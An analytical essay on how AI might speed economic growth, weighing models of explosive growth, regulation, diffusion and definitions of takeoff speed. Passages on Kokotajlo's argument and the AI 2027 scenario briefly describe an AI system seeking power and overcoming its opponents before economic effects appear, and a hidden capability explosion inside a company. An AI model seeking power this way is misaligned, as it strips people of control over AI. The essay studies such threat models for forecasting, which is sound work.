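Those who expect AI to accelerate growth mainly argue that it would let investment produce workers, as in Davidson and Hadshar's loop of robots that build robots. Doubling the number of factories, machines and workers should about double output, and if some of the workers do research, technology improves as well. New ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate as long as doubling all inputs other than ideas raised output by at least 60%.

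Growth could also explode without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. At 2023 prices, computing power equal to a human brain would cost an estimated $15,000 or so per worker. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power as the estimate assumes, the economy would have to invest everything it made. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, so it is a poor guide to physical work.

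The remaining argument is that AI could cause a one-time jump in output. If AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold, which counts as explosive growth if it happens within 17 years. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise about 27-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu took their range of elasticities from estimates for capital and labour, which are probably too high for tasks.

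They also discuss a case close to the worked example above, in which a quarter of tasks still need people and the elasticity is about a third. They find it quite plausible that growth would not explode in this case. Output could still rise eightfold, but this would have to happen within eight years for growth to average 30% a year. They consider both values unfavourable to their argument. A quarter is plausible, though, if laws and the limits of robots keep people involved in most of the work in regulated physical sectors.

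They also argue that the last tasks to be automated matter most. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and automated tasks cost almost nothing. Automating another 1% of all tasks raises output by about 4% when people still do half of them, but quadruples it when people do only 2%. Steady automation could therefore produce decades of modest growth followed by a sudden surge, and the modest growth would be weak evidence against the surge.

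Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy leave plenty of room for growth. Built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and by their figures the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Those figures show how large the economy could become, but a developer who wants to build on the rest of the land still needs permission and a grid connection. They take the slow automation of physical work more seriously as an obstacle. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive, they note, if it took 80 years, but they doubt that full automation could take longer than 30 to 40 years.

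### Could regulation prevent it?

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because governments would have to give up enormous wealth and perhaps a military advantage, and limits on training AI would get harder to enforce as the cost of training fell. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

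This argument applies better to rules on AI itself than to rules on the sectors that use it. A smuggled spinning machine could run in any shed, but a developer can't hide an apartment block from a planning board. Local rules can also last without an international agreement, as American towns' restrictions on manufactured homes have for half a century.

However, explosive growth in world output would not require every country to change its rules. Suppose a country with 5% of world output removes all its obstacles and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2%. After about nine years, that country would produce more than half of world output, and world growth would pass 30%. This assumes that the country's robots work and that it can get enough materials. If so, a few permissive places could affect world growth more than how strict rules are on average.

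The gains from reform would also grow over time. In the worked example, doubling the slow sectors' productivity would increase total output by 14% today, and by 63% once the fast sectors have become ten times as productive. But by then 77% of workers would be in the slow sectors, and many of them might vote to block automation.

### How automation spreads and where workers go

Two models from 2026 deal with the transition itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) assumes that AI gets better at a task by using data from earlier work on it, and that some of the data also help with related tasks. If a group of closely related tasks produces plenty of data, firms automate it quickly. They automate outlying sectors later, once enough useful data reach them. In the model, machines eventually do nearly everything as long as a chain of related tasks connects every part of the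 economy.

With a fixed amount of capital, the last part of this process is very slow because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it were proportional to 1/time, for instance, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. When the economy can also build more machines, growth explodes while wages stagnate. The model has no dates, so we can't use it to predict whether automation will take 5 or 50 years to reach the outlying sectors.

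The model fits the contrast between programming, where data are plentiful, and robotics, where they are scarce. It doesn't include regulators, but its logic suggests that a ban does extra damage to progress, because a state that keeps out driverless cars also prevents them from collecting data on its roads.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the total amount of automation constant and varies only its speed. He assumes the economy can retrain only a limited number of people each year. When firms automate faster, the queue for retraining gets longer and more people give up on work. In the slower case, AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use, and 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the faster case, it takes 4.4 years, and 26% leave. AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% to offset the faster transition's cost to society.

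In the worked example, 52 of every 100 workers move within ten years, or 5.2% of the workforce a year. That is twice his retraining limit of about 2.6% a year. At his limit, the move would take about 20 years, and average growth would fall from about 12% a year to 6%. The limit is an assumption, and young people can train for the slow sectors from the start. Still, a slow sector can reduce growth just by taking a long time to train newcomers.

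Checking AI's work may be another weak link. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI's output keeps getting cheaper, but people have limited time to check it and limited capacity to accept liability for it. The doctor who signs every AI prescription in Utah is an example. Catalini and colleagues warn that competition will push firms to skip the checks, which would increase both measured output and the number of hidden faults.

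### US productivity in late 2026

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked did not change. In manufacturing, productivity fell.

| Growth in output per hour | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Over the past year | Annual average since late 2019 | Long-run annual average |
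|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses outside farming | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.2% (since 1947) |
| Manufacturing | −0.5% | −0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% (since 1987) |

Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and cut jobs in November, Mutikani (2026) reports for Reuters. She suggests that the surge in productivity could explain the sluggish job gains. Weak hiring could also have raised productivity, which is output per hour worked and so rises when firms put off hiring while sales hold up.

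Manufacturing productivity lags the total, as it would in a fast economy with a slow physical sector, but its stagnation began long before generative AI. It grew by only 0.1% a year between 2007 and 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns that its output measures for manufacturing and for business as a whole are not directly comparable.

A single quarter is weak evidence. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, and new data raised it by 1.3 points within weeks. The same update turned a small gain in manufacturing into a decline. Over the past year, total productivity grew only slightly faster than its long-run average.

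Even a lasting increase in productivity would not show that AI caused it. Output per hour also rises when firms give workers more equipment of any kind, or when industries with high output per worker expand. The data centre boom could therefore raise the figures before any customer has saved time by using the new chips. The figures could also understate AI's effect, because they leave out some of the investment firms make in reorganising (the productivity J-curve). Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could cause such a fall, but the share had been falling since about 2000.

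Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, a modest effect that would take a long time to detect. If quarterly growth typically strays from its average by three percentage points, statisticians would need about 144 quarters, or 36 years, to be reasonably confident that AI had added that much. They could detect the effect sooner by comparing firms or industries that adopted AI at different times.

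A large effect would be much easier to see. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, income per person would already be growing by more than 4% a year, but American business output grew by 2.6% over the past year. At 15% a year, output would double in five years, and a few quarters of data would be enough to detect the faster growth.

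## What delay means for forecasts of takeoff speed

Over the past year, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but American business output grew by only 2.6%. An economist might conclude from the growth figure that takeoff has not begun, while a mathematician might conclude from the proof that it is well under way, because they define takeoff differently. Delays in hospitals, on roads and on building sites affect forecasts differently depending on which definition the forecasts use.

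### Output or capability

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by world output. His definition, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, requires output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in world output in modern history. AI Impacts also checked whether past accelerations had been as gradual as this definition requires. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, though estimates of world output for that period are very rough.

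Other definitions depend on what AI can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed people's abilities in nearly every field. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures from an earlier point. He counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. AI can meet this definition before organisations have made those changes.

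Davidson guesses that the step from 20% to 100% requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If people did all the research, effective compute would roughly triple each year and the step would take about eight years. AI help with the research shortens this to a median of about three years in his simulations. In a tenth of the simulations the step takes less than ten months, and in another tenth it takes more than 12 years.

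| Definition | Start | End | Effect of slow sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in four years | World output doubles in one year | Direct |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Mostly through computing power |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Mostly through computing power |

### How delay can make takeoff look faster

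Slow sectors do not always make takeoff slow by Christiano's definition. A reply in the discussion *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, models world output simply as human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output *a* grows by a factor *m* each year, the first one-year doubling starts when 1 + *ma* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1/(*m* − 2).

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
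|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Twice human output | 2.9 times | Slow |
| 3 | Equal to human output | 2.0 times | Borderline |
| 4 | Half of human output | 1.5 times | Fast |

Suppose AI's potential output triples every year, but laws prevent anyone from using AI until its potential output equals human output. If everyone then adopts AI within a year, total output quadruples in that year with no earlier doubling. Takeoff is then fast by Christiano's definition, even though the technology improved at the same rate as in the borderline case.

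A lasting delay can prevent both doublings. In the earlier example with a limit on retraining, output grew by about 6% a year, so it would take 12 years to double. Takeoff would then be neither slow nor fast by Christiano's definition, even if AI had become superintelligent.

The model assumes that AI can fully replace people. If AI and people work better together, AI raises output earlier and takeoff is slower. The reply still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30% earlier, and says the answer may depend on how one values AI research compared with other work.

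### Kokotajlo's argument against using GDP

In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that economic output is a poor measure of when powerful AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. He cared most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI could cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but the two may require different capabilities and come after different delays.

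A robotaxi company has to build cars and get permits before it adds much to output, whereas an AI system seeking power would only have to overcome its opponents. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies take years to deploy useful AI, and the point of no return comes before they do. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. In another, human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which is too expensive for most jobs but cheap enough for a few decisive ones.

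Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this comparison. It is also weak evidence about how quickly AI could gain power, since the conquests took about two centuries.

Christiano objected that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies. Companies could therefore deploy a system and speed up the economy months or years before they had a much better one. This is plausible for software, where programmers can adopt a new model the day it comes out, but less plausible for medicines, since each new drug spends years in trials.

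Davidson's framework supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. Suppose AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2031. Davidson estimates that the 2028 systems could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if everyone used them wherever it was profitable. If they took five years to spread, the full gain would not appear until 2033, two years after AI could do every cognitive task. Davidson thinks that AI capable of killing everyone could arrive before AI has actually added $10 trillion a year.

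This means that ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that dangerous AI is still far off, though it doesn't show that AI will seize power.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to help build the next. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person. But OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of the research. By late 2027, a later model makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025).

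Physical industry follows. In the version where the race continues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI can build robots and factories without the usual bureaucracy. Kokotajlo told The Star's columnist that, if people kept AI under control, most people's lives might be much the same in 2030, with zones full of robot factories nearby.

Such a zone could grow very fast for years before it had much effect on world output. Suppose the zone starts with 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, roughly the rate Davidson and Hadshar estimate for fully automated industry, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. After four years, the zone would add only about 1.4 percentage points to world growth, but after about nine years world growth would pass 30%.

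The zones would remove the legal delays, but the first robots would still need durable hands, gears and factories.

A revised model released in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had, mainly because AI was expected to speed up research less before that point. Expectations about how long hospitals or factories take to adopt AI had not changed.

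### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to diffuse slowly and humans to stay in control. They doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. They focus on power over the environment, which they argue people using AI will keep.

A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, compares this with a claim about chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, which he said could beat any computer alone. By about 2013, adding a person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards speed, while in many other fields people are already close to the best possible performance because outcomes are partly random. That may be true of predicting elections, but it is not true of mathematics, where people had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160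 years.

According to the critique, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but slow adoption shows how institutions behave and doesn't tell us what AI can become. The seven cases fit this view. In Utah, for example, doctors still approve every AI prescription renewal, but that does not limit what a model can do.

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the AI 2027 authors published a joint essay on their common ground. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more general and capable, and that an AI system like that would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret explosion of AI capability inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed about how likely such a general and capable system was in the near future, and the speed of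 AI adoption in hospitals would not settle that disagreement.

Slow adoption also doesn't settle how dangerous AI is in the hands of criminals. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that their argument about jobs depends on diffusion, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Slow adoption can increase the risk of misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A criminal could use a new model against a hospital's computers on the day it is released, while the hospital might take weeks to test and install a fix.

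Biological attacks involve more physical work. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, and each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer such defences to strict limits on AI models, partly because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They admit that the American government has been slow to invest in these defences.

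### What limits AI research

Two models from 2026 examine whether AI research could speed itself up without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI's ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that making algorithms twice as efficient raises an AI model's score by about 4.5 points. To keep progress accelerating, that better model would have to more than double the research effort, or increase it by about 15% for each point, because new improvements get harder to find.

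The best available estimate is that engineers' productivity rises by about 9% for each one-point rise in AI scores. It comes from Anthropic engineers who said AI made them four times as productive, after scores had risen by roughly 16 points. Such self-reports tend to be too high, so the true figure is probably lower. But Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

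More AI researchers may not speed up progress proportionally, partly because experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If AI produced ten times as many ideas, the company would still have to choose which ones to test on the chips it has.

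The need for human judgement may also slow research, because AI has been worse at choosing a promising direction than at writing the code to test it. This limit seems to be weakening. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Good training data could also run short.

Progress could also be uneven. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but slowly at work where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

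*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI improvement. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, but if the number of chips is fixed, each task gets less computing power. More efficient AI does more work per chip, but the tasks that only people can do then limit the pace of research. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough.

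In Tadepalli's simulations, this happens 49% of the time. Efficiency is usually the limiting factor, with an estimated return of 1.07, barely above the required 1, and a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49% may be too high.

These models and the companies' own reports measure different things. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed doesn't show that the acceleration could continue without new chips and staff, and Google DeepMind's report of no significant acceleration doesn't rule it out for 2027.

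Neither model includes hospitals, roads or building sites. An AI researcher can test a new training method without approval from a medical board or planning committee. Davidson similarly expects short delays when AI companies deploy systems internally, because those systems face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers.

Slow sectors can still affect AI research by reducing AI companies' revenue. Suppose these sectors would have provided 30% of that revenue but instead provide nothing. If revenue triples every year, as it roughly has across the industry, the companies reach any given level of revenue about four months late. If it grows by only 50% a year, the delay is about 11 months. The effect on research could be smaller, because investors pay for much of it before the revenue arrives, or larger if investors lose confidence.

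### Which forecasts should change?

The table sorts forecasts by how delays in regulated physical sectors should affect them.

| Effect of delay | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Total output, jobs for drivers and nurses, deaths from disease | People have to change physical work, often with official permission |
| Small | AI research, mathematics, cyber attacks | The work happens on computers, and few outsiders have to approve it |
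| Indirect, through computing power | The size of training runs, the number of AI agents, the price of using them | Data centres need land, power and equipment |

Delay should greatly lower confidence in a forecast that new AI-designed drugs will sharply reduce cancer deaths by 2031, because at the current pace a molecule that AI designed today would reach pharmacies in about 2036. Forecasts that rely on better diagnosis or better use of existing drugs can be more optimistic, though licensing still matters. Job forecasts should also distinguish between occupations, since an accountant's work can change long before an electrician's.

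The effect of an obstacle to expanding computing power depends on how long it lasts. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A few cancellations only move construction elsewhere, but a lasting power shortage could delay both capability takeoff and output.

Some forecasts belong in more than one group. For example, the date when robots will do most factory work depends on AI research for the software, computing power for training, and how fast companies can build gears and factories. Anyone making such a forecast should estimate each delay separately, because a breakthrough in software would leave the other two delays in place.

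### What surveys say about adoption

In recent years, forecasters have come to expect advanced AI much sooner. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a survey the year before, that date was 2060.

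The same 2023 survey put the full automation of labour at 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the 69-year gap partly to the time needed for economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. One question asked about tasks and the other about occupations, so the gap mainly shows how much wording affects the answers and is poor evidence of how long researchers expect adoption to take.

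In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030. That is about three times the 5.7% that Bick and colleagues found in August 2025, but it would still leave most working hours without generative AI.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Many experts had therefore been too cautious about mathematics, where adoption hardly matters, but this doesn't show that they were too cautious about working hours.

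Company executives expect modest effects. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which is close to Cowen's estimate for economic growth. Executives know their own firms well, but they may not have considered how much AI could improve in that time.

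Forecasts about AI research are more divided. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert saw a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) saw an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the executives' forecasts about their firms could both be right.

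### More time to adapt, less warning

If AI capabilities grow quickly but economic output grows slowly, workers and governments get more time to deal with lost jobs. A state could train more electricians while AI is still confined mostly to office work, and adjust the programme as employment figures come in. Training an electrician takes years, so the extra time helps only if people use it to prepare.

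The gap between what AI can do and its observed economic effects also means less warning of dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing safety and security measures on AI's capabilities, and labour policies on observed economic effects. It suggests that governments reconsider their plans if, for instance, AI completes multi-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research.

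A hospital can follow the same approach. When a new model passes a medical test, the hospital doesn't need to replace its staff, but it should protect its computers before attackers can use that model. Waiting until AI's effects appear in national output would leave those computers exposed for years.

Governments can follow jobs and output through public statistics, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about how fast AI is improving itself. They can keep that evidence private, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. If a company's research suddenly accelerated, people outside it might not know until it released a new model or chose to tell them.
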